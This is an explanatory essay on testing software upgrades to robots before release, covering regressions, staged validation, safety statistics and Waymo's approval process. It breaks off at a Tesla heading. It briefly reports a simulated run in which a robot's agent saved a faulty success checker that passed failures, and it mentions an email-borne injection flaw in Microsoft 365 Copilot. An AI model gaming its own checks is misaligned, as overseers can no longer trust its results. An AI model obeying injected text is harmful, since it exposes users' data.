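# Testing Software Upgrades to Capable Robots Before Release

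## What a software upgrade changes in a robot

A robot reads sensors, computes what to do next and drives motors to do it. Software does the computing, and the maker can keep changing it after the robot leaves the factory, often over a network connection. In May 2026 Quasi Robotics announced version 3.2 of the software for its Model C2, a self-driving cart that moves materials around warehouses and other large buildings. The release doubled the largest floor plan the cart can work in, to 500,000 square feet, and improved its stopping precision from 0.4 metres to 0.1. In November 2026 Noetix Robotics released an update for its humanoid robot Bumi. According to Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026), it covered speech, dancing, daily operation and the coordination of several robots.

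An *upgrade* is any change to software, model weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), settings or maps that can alter what a robot can do or how it behaves. The definition is deliberately wide, so even one edited number in a settings file counts. It applies to factory arms, mobile robots, humanoids, home robots and driverless cars. Robots of one type tend to run the same software, so a single upload, including any mistake in it, can reach a whole fleet overnight.

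### The layers, from the motors up

Engineers split a robot's software into layers largely because the jobs run at different speeds. A hand has to tighten on a slipping glass within milliseconds, while planning how to clear the table can take seconds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three such layers in a commercial humanoid. System 2 interprets language and scenes and sets goals. System 1 turns camera, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 handles balance and contact, 1,000 times a second.

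The lowest layer is firmware, the software inside the motor and safety electronics. Motor firmware turns a command into current. Safety firmware detects forbidden states and slows or stops the machine. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, adds, among other things, functions that monitor speed limits and cap stopping time and distance. An upgrade to this layer can change how hard a robot brakes, or how fast it can move before the safety firmware intervenes. Upgrades to other software can also affect this layer. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that two processes on one computer share its power supply, operating system and memory, so a safety process that runs on the same computer as the task software is not independent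 of it.

The next layer, motion control, turns a desired movement into joint commands that the body can follow. The body never follows them perfectly. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoids, notes that low-level control, the robot's dynamics and contact can all make the real motion differ from the one specified by the layer above. A new motion controller can therefore change how a robot moves even when the layers above it are unchanged. Figure made an unusually large change at this level, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a single neural network.

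A robot's perception software uses camera images and laser readings to detect objects and people and estimate how far away they are. An upgrade can change which things the robot detects and where it places them, and this can affect safety even when the software isn't labelled as safety-related. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, followed the testing of a disinfection robot that switches off its ultraviolet lamps when its cameras detect a person nearby. If a new detector misses people whom the old one found, the lamps stay on and expose them to ultraviolet light.

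The learned policy sits above perception, and in many recent robots the two are merged. It is a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to movements, trained on human demonstrations, trial and error, or both. One policy may serve many tasks. The company announcement *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026) presents as a selling point a single model that covers packing, picking and folding, so that adding a task means extending the same system. Because the tasks share a model, retraining it for folding can also disrupt packing.

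Some robots also have a language-model planner, which breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps and picks a skill for each. A new planner can change which jobs the robot attempts, and in what order, without changing any individual movement.

Maps and settings contain no program code, and people easily forget them. A new map can open a corridor that the robot never used before. Settings can matter more than code. In the robot cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers, a laser scanner measures the distance d from the arm to the nearest person. The arm stops when d falls to an inner boundary d₀, runs at its nominal speed beyond an outer boundary d₁, and in between runs at a fraction

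s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

of that speed. Suppose d₀ is 0.5 metres and d₁ is 1.5 metres (illustrative figures). A person standing 1 metre away halves the arm's speed. If somebody shrinks d₁ to 1 metre to save cycle time, the same person on the same spot now stands beside an arm at full speed.

The layers also depend on one another. *Physical AI* treats a release as one bundle of weights, controller settings, firmware, calibration and the code that links them, because test results apply to that bundle and changing any part can invalidate them. For instance, if new weights are released with an old convention for units or scaling, a useful correction can become an unintended movement.

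### Why a retrained policy is not a patch

An ordinary patch changes code that people can read. An engineer can compare the old and new versions and trace what else uses the changed lines. The patched function will usually return the same output for the same input, so one test is enough to show how it handles that input.

When engineers retrain a robot's model, they lose most of the readable record of what changed. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a published robot model with 4.14 billion weights, and the more successful of two recipes updated about 430 million of them. Nobody could tell from a list of those small numerical changes that, say, the arm now approaches cups from the left. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, write that a retrained skill "carries no changelog", that engineers have to check its behaviour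 statistically, and that some faults may surface only in the field.

A robot's behaviour varies from run to run even when its software stays the same, so comparing versions requires statistics. Cowling had a low-cost arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while ignoring two red ones, from ten fixed starting layouts. When he tested the same saved model twice, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. Ten trials are therefore weak evidence of whether an upgrade changed the robot's performance.

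Training also adds variation because it uses random numbers, for example to order the data, and a different random seed gives a different model. A team that repeats the same training recipe on the same data may therefore get a robot that behaves differently. Qin and colleagues found that on one long simulated task, the peak success rate of a single method ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the seed.

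The contrast is not absolute, because hand-written code can also be hard to predict. It can have timing faults that appear in one run in a thousand. Quasi's notes for version 3.2 mention improved route planning, but a warehouse manager couldn't work out from that phrase, or from the code behind it, which aisles the carts will now use more often. With a patch, though, the engineers at least know where to look.

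### Baseline, candidate, regression

Testing an upgrade means comparing two versions. The *baseline* is the version now in service, together with its measured performance. The *candidate* is the new version. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that tries a candidate policy over a fixed window of trials and compares its success rate with the recent rate of the policy in service. The system keeps the old policy ready as a fallback throughout and reverts to it if the candidate falls short.

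A *regression* is something the old version did correctly or safely that the new version does not. An upgrade can cause regressions even when it improves average performance. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), on image classifiers, gave the standard measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model is right on 90 images out of 100 and the new one on 93. The new one may have gained 8 and lost 5, for a negative flip rate of 5%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases the lost images include ones that the model classifies with high confidence.

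The measure is harder to apply to robots. Two classifiers can be tested on the same image, but two robot policies can't be tested in exactly the same scene, because objects shift and light changes. Either policy might also fail a given trial by chance. One success with the old version followed by one failure with the new is therefore weak evidence of a regression. A higher failure rate over many trials is much better evidence.

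### A grasping model that also changes speed

Suppose robot arms in a warehouse pick items from bins while people restock the shelves beside them, and the arms drop too many plastic bags. The team records new demonstrations with bags and retrains the grasping model to reduce drops, without asking for any change in speed. The team finds that the retrained model drops fewer bags.

The arm may speed up anyway if more practised operators recorded the bag demonstrations. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* that a policy trained on demonstrations picks up the pace of the people who gave them, including their hesitations. The size of the change is hard to predict from the data. When Moon and colleagues trained a policy on only the fastest episodes of a large collection, whose pace was 1.5 times that of the whole, the policy ran just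 1.07 times faster.

Other training methods reward speed directly. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) improved a policy with a reward that subtracts a point for every time step before the task succeeds, so finishing sooner scores higher. Successful completions per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks, partly because the robot failed less.

A test that counts only successful grasps can miss a change in speed. Moon and colleagues deliberately built a faster cup-stacking policy, which took 3.50 seconds compared with 6.02 for the default. Each policy succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

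When a person is near the arm, the distance rule above limits it to a fraction of its nominal speed. If the new model's whole motion is 1.72 times faster and that speed becomes the nominal one, the arm is also 1.72 times faster at every distance inside the ramp. With the same brakes, it needs about three times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A protective zone that was large enough for the old model may be too small for the new one. A separate hard speed limit would catch this if it were set low enough, but the old model may never have come near that limit, leaving the team with no experience of operating there. Although the upgrade appears in the change record as "fewer dropped bags", its tests therefore have to measure the arm's speed near people.

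### The steps of staged validation

*Staged validation* means testing a candidate in steps of growing realism and exposure, each of which it must pass before the next. A *promotion gate*, a rule that the team fixes beforehand, decides from the results whether the candidate advances. The usual order is this:

1. Simulation. The candidate controls a simulated robot for thousands of runs, cheaply and with nobody at risk. The results are only as good as the simulated friction, contact and light.
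2. Tests with real hardware on a bench. The candidate runs on the robot's own electronics, at first against a simulated body and then with a real arm or base in the laboratory. Timing faults tend to show up here.
3. Closed site. The complete robot does its job in a mock-up or a fenced area, with trained staff and no public.
4. Shadow mode. The candidate receives live sensor data from robots in service while the old version controls them, and engineers compare what each would do.
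5. Canary group. A small set of working robots receives the release first, and the rest of the fleet stays on the old version for comparison.
6. Staged rollout. The release goes to growing shares of the fleet, with a decision at each step to continue, pause or reverse. Reversing means a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version.

Software companies already use canary groups, gates and rollback for online services. Shadow mode is limited on robots because the robot never carries out the candidate software's actions, so nobody sees what would have followed from them. *Physical AI* makes the same point about replaying recorded data, since different actions would have produced different observations.

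The order isn't fixed either. The engineers whom Ortega and colleagues studied tested single components in real buildings early. They tested person detection with the robot standing still, then moving, then during a full disinfection run. This early exposure to real surroundings narrowed the gap between development and deployment.

### Degrees of "untested"

People call an upgrade untested in four rather different situations, and an argument about one of them may not carry over to another.

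If someone changes even one setting after the last test, the upgrade may be released with a combination of software and settings that nobody has ever run.

A software upgrade may have run only in simulation. Simulation results are still evidence of how the software will perform on a physical robot. Figure trained its System 0 network entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and it then worked on physical robots. However, that success does not show that the next network trained in simulation will transfer as well.

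A third possibility is that the upgrade has run on only one robot. Robots that share a model name still differ in camera placement, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware. *Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one gripper revision, and a trial on a single robot could miss it completely.

Finally, the software may have run only in conditions that differ from those the robot will work in. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the scene partway through simulated tasks and compared each run with an undisturbed one. Across fourteen policies, the change caused failures in between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that had succeeded without it. Even an ordinary condition such as lighting can differ. Cowling's main tests used the same setup as the demonstrations, but with roughly half the light. Engineers call the places, conditions and tasks for which a robot is approved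 its *operating domain*, and good results from outside that domain are only limited evidence of how the robot will perform within it.

A *first-time upgrade* is either the first upgrade a robot type has received or the first of its kind. It can fall under any of these headings, and there is no earlier upgrade to judge it by.

### The question and four answers

Should a company install an upgrade on robots in service, around people, when that upgrade has not passed staged validation for those robots and those conditions? And if it should not, what must a testing regime contain? Four answers compete:

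- Validate every release: no upgrade reaches a working robot until it has passed each stage.
- Release early and learn: real use shows faults that no test finds, so send upgrades out soon, watch closely and fix quickly.
- Rely on a trusted safety layer: verify a simple *fallback controller*, which takes over when the main one nears an unsafe state, and let the rest of the software change without full retesting.
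- Approve the change process in advance: a regulator agrees beforehand which kinds of change a company may make and how it will test them, and the company then releases within those bounds.

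## The case for validating every upgrade before release

Supporters of the strictest policy, validating every release, hold that a candidate must first pass every stage of testing that puts no member of the public at risk, and that only a few robots should get it then. Some testing still happens after the first customers receive the upgrade, because canary groups and staged rollouts use working robots.

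Supporters of validating every upgrade base their case on four claims: safety evidence applies only to one version of the software, in one body and one operating domain; a change in one part can disrupt parts that nobody touched; one release exposes a whole fleet to the same fault; and nobody can undo an injury.

### How much of the old record the new version inherits

Suppose a fleet has worked for a million robot-hours (robots multiplied by hours of operation) without hurting anybody, and the company then changes the software. Under the usual statistical methods, the count of safe hours starts again from zero. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that these methods assume the probability of failure was the same when the data were collected as it will be in future use. A change to the system or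 its surroundings breaks that assumption.

A robot's body matters as well as its code, because software that works on one machine can fail on another. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 while running navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One routine had no use on the new rocket, but engineers had left it in to avoid requalifying the component. Because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, a number in that routine overflowed and the navigation unit shut down.

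A robot's record from before an upgrade probably still counts for something. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much. In its example, the maker of a driverless car wants to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers. Under classical statistics, the maker needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident, from design work and simulation, that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs only 69 million.

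Now the maker replaces version A, which has driven those 69 million miles, with version B. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. B then needs this many fatality-free miles of its own to support the same claim:

| Confidence φ that B is no worse than A | Further miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The figures are deliberately conservative, because Zhao and colleagues assume the least favourable set of beliefs that fits what the assessor has stated. Even so, one percentage point of doubt about the change adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence in the change, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though A's clean record counts in B's favour. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting A's design but believes only that B is probably no worse than A.

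So a great deal depends on φ. In the best case, engineers add an independent safety monitor and leave everything else alone, so that B can fail only where A would have failed too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues study cases like this, in which the assessor trusts the improvement no matter how safe A really was. If A's clean record grows without limit and B has handled n demands (trips, say) without failure, the assessor's confidence that B's failure probability is below a required bound p is at least

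φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the stricter level that the designers aimed for. With n = 0 this is simply φ. However long the old version has run, its record can't guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessor has in the change itself.

A retrained policy is far from that best case. Nobody can show that it fails only where its predecessor failed, and negative flips are cases where it fails and its predecessor succeeded. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of machine-learned components probably can't support a reliability claim, because the models are too hard to explain.

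More recent work does favour partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. The software is unchanged in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Evidence gathered before a policy was retrained would presumably count for even less.

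In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, applies the argument to Waymo, the robotaxi company, which issued a recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses. If the fault had been there all along, he argues, Waymo either didn't know about it or didn't act on it. If it was new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven by different software and didn't predict how the cars would behave around school buses. He doesn't claim to know which is true. He also counts two failed attempts at a fix, which is a reason to validate repairs too, even when they are meant only to remove a fault.

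### Parts that nobody touched

The warehouse arm sped up as a side effect of retraining. Upgrades can also have side effects on the safety equipment around a robot. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 review of robots that improve through their own practice, Luo, Bai and colleagues argue that a guard (software that blocks dangerous commands) can be relied on only with the controller, units and recovery routines that engineers checked it with.

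Many robot policies output numbers in a standard range, which other software converts into physical movement, and retraining can change the conversion. Suppose a guard caps commands at 0.5, which corresponded to 25 centimetres a second before retraining and corresponds to 40 afterwards (illustrative figures). The arm can now move faster, even though nobody has edited the guard.

Other updates break other assumptions. A new policy may respond too late for the guard's timing. A new recovery routine may leave an object where the gripper can't reach it. An updated success checker may stop detecting damage, so faulty attempts go into the next round of training as good examples. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated run of a system called SEAR in which the robot's agent saved a faulty checker. Of the 699 attempts the checker later passed, 91% were failures. The run ended with a 4.6% success rate,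 compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two sibling runs without that checker.

The proposed remedy is mostly record-keeping. Engineers record which component versions they used for each safety check. When one of those versions changes, they mark the check as stale and run it again. This is a design proposal inferred from known failures, and nobody has yet tried it over several generations of a robot that revises itself. *Physical AI* has a simpler rule for new weights, which makes validation, release and activation on a robot separate steps, with validation first.

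A fallback controller doesn't remove the need to validate an upgrade. Zhao and colleagues note that thoroughly retraining a component changes which failures a safety subsystem faces, including the ones it can't handle. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular vehicle it monitors. Even if a monitor caught nearly all of the old model's mistakes, engineers can infer rather little about how well it will catch the different mistakes a new model makes.

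Some direct evidence supports checking updates before adopting them. In a study cited by Luo and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly revise the software around a robot agent in simulated tasks. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success from 51% to 67%. In contrast, Ma and Wu (2026) found in a synthetic pushing task that a very cautious acceptance test rejected every update, and that adopting every update produced better learning than either test they tried. However, a bad update in that task causes only a failed push, so the result provides little evidence about robots that can hurt someone.

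### One fault in every robot

Robots running the same software tend to misread a situation together, whereas a human driver who misreads it does so alone. During a power outage in San Francisco, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). The cars are trained to call for remote guidance at a dead traffic light, but the outage had knocked out both the lights and the cellular networks. No upgrade caused this, but it shows how a weakness in behaviour that all the cars share can cause problems across a city.

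Fleets are already large enough that a rare fault in an upgrade can cause frequent accidents. Government Technology's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* reports that one recall covered more than 3,000 cars. If 3,000 robots each work ten hours a day, the fleet runs 30,000 robot-hours a day. A new fault that causes an accident once in 10,000 robot-hours would then cause three accidents a day, or about 21 if the company needs a week to recognise the pattern and withdraw the release.

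This arithmetic also poses a problem for the strict view. Ten test robots working the same hours would need a hundred days, on average, to encounter the fault once. Testing before release will therefore miss many faults this rare, so the argument supports using a small canary group at least as much as it supports longer laboratory testing.

Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back a release restores only the computer's state and can't repair an object the robot has crushed. They conclude that limits on what a trial can do have to be in place before anyone admits the update. Online services can rely on rollback as their main defence because most of their mistakes are reversible, but a company that moves 60-kilogram machines around people can't do the same unless most of its mistakes are reversible too.

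### The first upgrade of its kind

A company knows very little about what its first upgrade will do to a robot, but after shipping forty, it knows roughly what to expect.

The team has little baseline data for judging an upgrade. It will have results from the pre-launch tests, but perhaps no record of ordinary service in a form that allows a comparison, and it won't know how much the figures vary from week to week when nothing has changed. If a robot's arms drop 3% of items after the upgrade and dropped 2% in the launch tests, the team can't tell whether the upgrade is to blame.

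A related difficulty is setting thresholds for a first upgrade. Waymo's staff write that data from releases already in the field help a maturing company calibrate how it approves the next one, but a first upgrade has no such data. The statistics above have the same gap. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues would have an assessor base φ partly on how often supposedly safer changes have turned out to be harmful. For the first change of its kind, the assessor has to take that frequency from other machines or guess it.

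Rollback is also unproven, because nobody has yet returned a robot of this type to an earlier version. The old software may not be able to read the maps or memory files that the new version has written. Luo and colleagues warn that an earlier grasping policy may no longer work with a revised model or runtime, so a rollback has to restore a whole set of compatible components. The update mechanism has never run on the fleet, and it may fail when a battery dies halfway through or on the few robots that left the factory with older firmware. A company can remove some of these unknowns with little effort by first releasing an update that changes only the version number, and then rolling it back.

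Evidence about how an upgrade performs in service can only come from putting it into service. Bishop and colleagues therefore work out how to begin small. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below an accepted level. Operation without mishaps extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner, so ten times as many robots reach it in a tenth of the calendar time. They expect the method to be much easier to apply to a self-moving crane in a factory than to a car sold to millions of people. For a first-time upgrade, this supports starting small and slowly rather than waiting for complete evidence, because the evidence would never be complete.

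### How Waymo approves a release

The fullest public account of release approval comes from Waymo's own staff. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company applies to each release candidate.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, by probability and worst plausible harm |
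| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, against a reference model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, against a human benchmark and earlier releases |
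| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of test scenarios, and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could injure people badly |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have resolved every bug in scope, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
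| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for serious ones |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with power to suspend the service |

Waymo's twelve criteria include both measurements of the car and checks on the company's own processes. Waymo sets a target for each before the review begins, but the review is looser than a promotion gate. Senior staff weigh the results together by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked deployments.

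Three levels of Waymo staff take part. Each method has an owner who runs it, proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and decides in which conditions, over how many miles, in which cities and at what pace the release goes out. A separate team, also at Waymo, documents and challenges the whole process.

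The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. An outsider can therefore learn what Waymo reviews and who signs off on a release, but not how bad a result would have to be to stop one.

Waymo, the company with the most experience of this problem, broadly follows the strict view that every upgrade should be validated before release. In *Safe to Deploy*, it writes that it repeats its original readiness analysis before any major advance, including "safety-relevant software updates", though someone has to decide which updates those are. Waymo also gives old evidence some credit by combining tests of the candidate with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant".

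### UL 4600 and changes

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. According to UL (2023), the organisation behind the standard, the company must argue that it has done a sound combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing for "the initial vehicle and each software update", but there is no fixed number of test miles.

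The last four words put UL 4600 on the side of the strict view, at least in principle, because each update needs its own argument, although the company chooses how much testing that argument requires. The outside check is modest. Conformance involves a self-audit and an independent assessment, but Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that the assessor may be an employee of the company. The assessment report states how far the company conforms but omits the contents of the safety case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

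### The cost objection and impact analysis

The obvious objection to validating every upgrade is that no company can afford it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and the software changes far more often than that. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say that repeating substantial road testing for each version seems unaffordable. Delaying a fix also leaves a known fault in service for longer.

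Supporters reply that engineers can validate every release without repeating every test. They can use *impact analysis*, which means listing what the change touches, tracing what depends on it, and rerunning the tests for those parts. If a delivery robot gets a new charging schedule, they retest docking, battery limits and perhaps the routes it takes when low on power, but not its gripper. The version-by-version record that Luo and colleagues propose would automate much of the tracing. The mileage figures above also support the reply, since an assessor who can justify 99% confidence in a change needs 19 million further miles instead of 275 million.

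Rerunning only the tests that an upgrade could affect works well for a change to the charging schedule, but much less well for the upgrades that matter most. When one neural network performs every task, retraining it could affect the results of nearly every test, so nearly all of them have to be run again.

Even with ordinary code, the analysis covers only the dependencies that somebody knows about. The Ariane engineers could have traced every link on their diagrams and still missed an assumption about horizontal speed that nobody had written down for the new rocket. Changing only 0.1% of the code is also not evidence of a small effect, because one wrong line or corrupted setting can disable a whole system.

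The engineers who classify a change as minor usually work for the company that wants to ship it, and under UL 4600 the person who checks them may work there too. A company can limit the damage from a wrong classification by running a fixed set of tests on every release, however its engineers classify the change. Simulation makes a large set of tests affordable. Tests on real hardware are still slow and expensive, but they are the most likely to reveal that an arm now brakes later than it used to.

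## The case for releasing early and learning from use

While a company tests an upgrade, its robots keep running the old version, with its faults. If the upgrade would prevent two injuries a month, a month of testing allows two injuries that an immediate release would have avoided. Supporters of early release think companies and regulators underrate this harm because nobody can identify the people a delayed upgrade would have protected, whereas investigators can identify someone hurt by a hasty one.

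Supporters of early release also think engineers learn less from tests than people hope. Engineers can only test for situations they have thought of, while robots in daily use encounter the rest, as often as they really occur. When a fault appears, the company can send a repair over the same network that delivered the upgrade.

### What waiting costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. The report compares allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

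The comparison uses a simple model in which the user enters assumptions about how fast traffic grows, how safe ordinary cars become, how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at launch and later, and how far owners can upgrade them. From these, it calculates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) point out in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model makes no forecast of its own.

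*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that RAND ran. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, reaching 80% of miles driven in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

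Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any scenario. It did about as well only if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Even so, they stopped short of recommending the loosest rule. Their report, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes it, suggests that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. Kalra's worry was that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole technology. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.)

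The study supports releasing an untested upgrade less strongly than it first appears to. It is about when driverless cars should start replacing human drivers, and its strict policy delays them by twenty years. An upgrade replaces earlier software that may already be fairly safe, and testing the upgrade takes weeks or months. The cars in RAND's two examples also improve over time, whereas an upgrade might make a robot worse.

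Airbags are a precedent for accepting an imperfect safety technology. Early designs endangered some occupants, and engineers improved them after they were on the road. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbag deployment had killed 320 people by the start of 2009 and that airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Waymo would gain from faster adoption of automated driving, but the airbag figures come from elsewhere. Far more people would probably have died during a long wait for a harmless airbag than were killed by the airbags. However, a new airbag design mostly reaches the road one new car at a time, so engineers have years to notice a problem.

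### Why test driving cannot settle the matter beforehand

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence and the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is the 275 million miles mentioned earlier. That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies during the test, and the harder cases need much more driving. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

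| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

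Smaller differences are even harder to detect. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, and the same formula gives about 51 billion for a 10% improvement. So a regulator who adopted the permissive policy in *The Enemy of Good* couldn't tell from test driving whether a car had met its standard. RAND acknowledges this problem and has no accepted method for solving it.

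Wide use produces mileage on this scale. If 1.7 million customers each drove 20 miles a day with a system switched on, they would cover 275 million miles in about eight days and 11 billion in about eleven months. No test fleet drives nearly that much, and I think this is the best argument for learning from use. But everyone on those roads bears the risk while the evidence comes in, and the company will probably have changed the software before the eleven months are up.

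The table also shows how much a company can learn before release. With a hundred cars, it can rule out a worse-than-human injury rate in about two months, if the cars injure nobody. Kalra and Paddock still recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

### A rule for comparing delay with risk

The harm from delay and the risk of a fault can go into one calculation. Let g be the number of injuries the upgrade prevents per month and d the number of months that testing takes. Let p be the chance that the upgrade has a serious fault, H the number of extra injuries a faulty release would cause, and q the chance that testing would catch the fault.

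Releasing at once costs pH extra injuries on average. Testing first costs gd injuries through delay, plus (1 − q)pH from faults that the tests miss. Releasing without testing is therefore better only when pH is less than gd + (1 − q)pH, which simplifies to

p < gd / (qH)

All the figures below are illustrative. Suppose gd is 2, H is 50 and q is 0.8. The limit is 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%. A company that puts the chance of a serious fault at 3% should release now, and one that puts it at 10% should test first.

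| Case | gd | H | q | Highest acceptable chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 50 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Tests catch few faults | 2 | 50 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Company withdraws a faulty version within a day | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Upgrade prevents many injuries | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Upgrade prevents none | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 0% |

If only use reveals faults, then q is low, and if companies can fix faults overnight, then H is low. When both are true, early release is often the better choice. But many real upgrades fall in the last row. New dance moves for a humanoid, for example, prevent no injuries, so delaying them makes nobody less safe and the argument from lives lost doesn't apply.

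The rule compares only releasing now with releasing after tests, so it doesn't show that either is better than keeping the old version. If tests catch almost nothing, skipping them makes sense, but the upgrade may still do more harm than good.

### When the old version is the danger

Security fixes are the strongest case for releasing an upgrade quickly. A vulnerability may do no harm for years while no attacker knows about it, but once attackers learn of it, every robot still running the old version is exposed. Because the robots share the same software, one method of attack may work on all of them.

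*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw publicly and Microsoft patched it. A robot whose language-model planner reads messages or web pages could have a similar flaw, and exploiting it might make the robot move.

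In the table, the limit is 50% when 20 injuries a month are at stake and testing takes a month. But a security patch is often a small change to readable code, and engineers may be able to test the affected parts in a day. The delay would then result in about 0.67 injuries, and the limit would fall to about 1.7%. So even in an emergency, a one-day test is worth doing unless the company is very sure of the patch. A testing regime therefore needs a faster process for urgent fixes. The company may also be able to disconnect the vulnerable function, or park the robots, during the test.

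### How Tesla releases driver-assistance software

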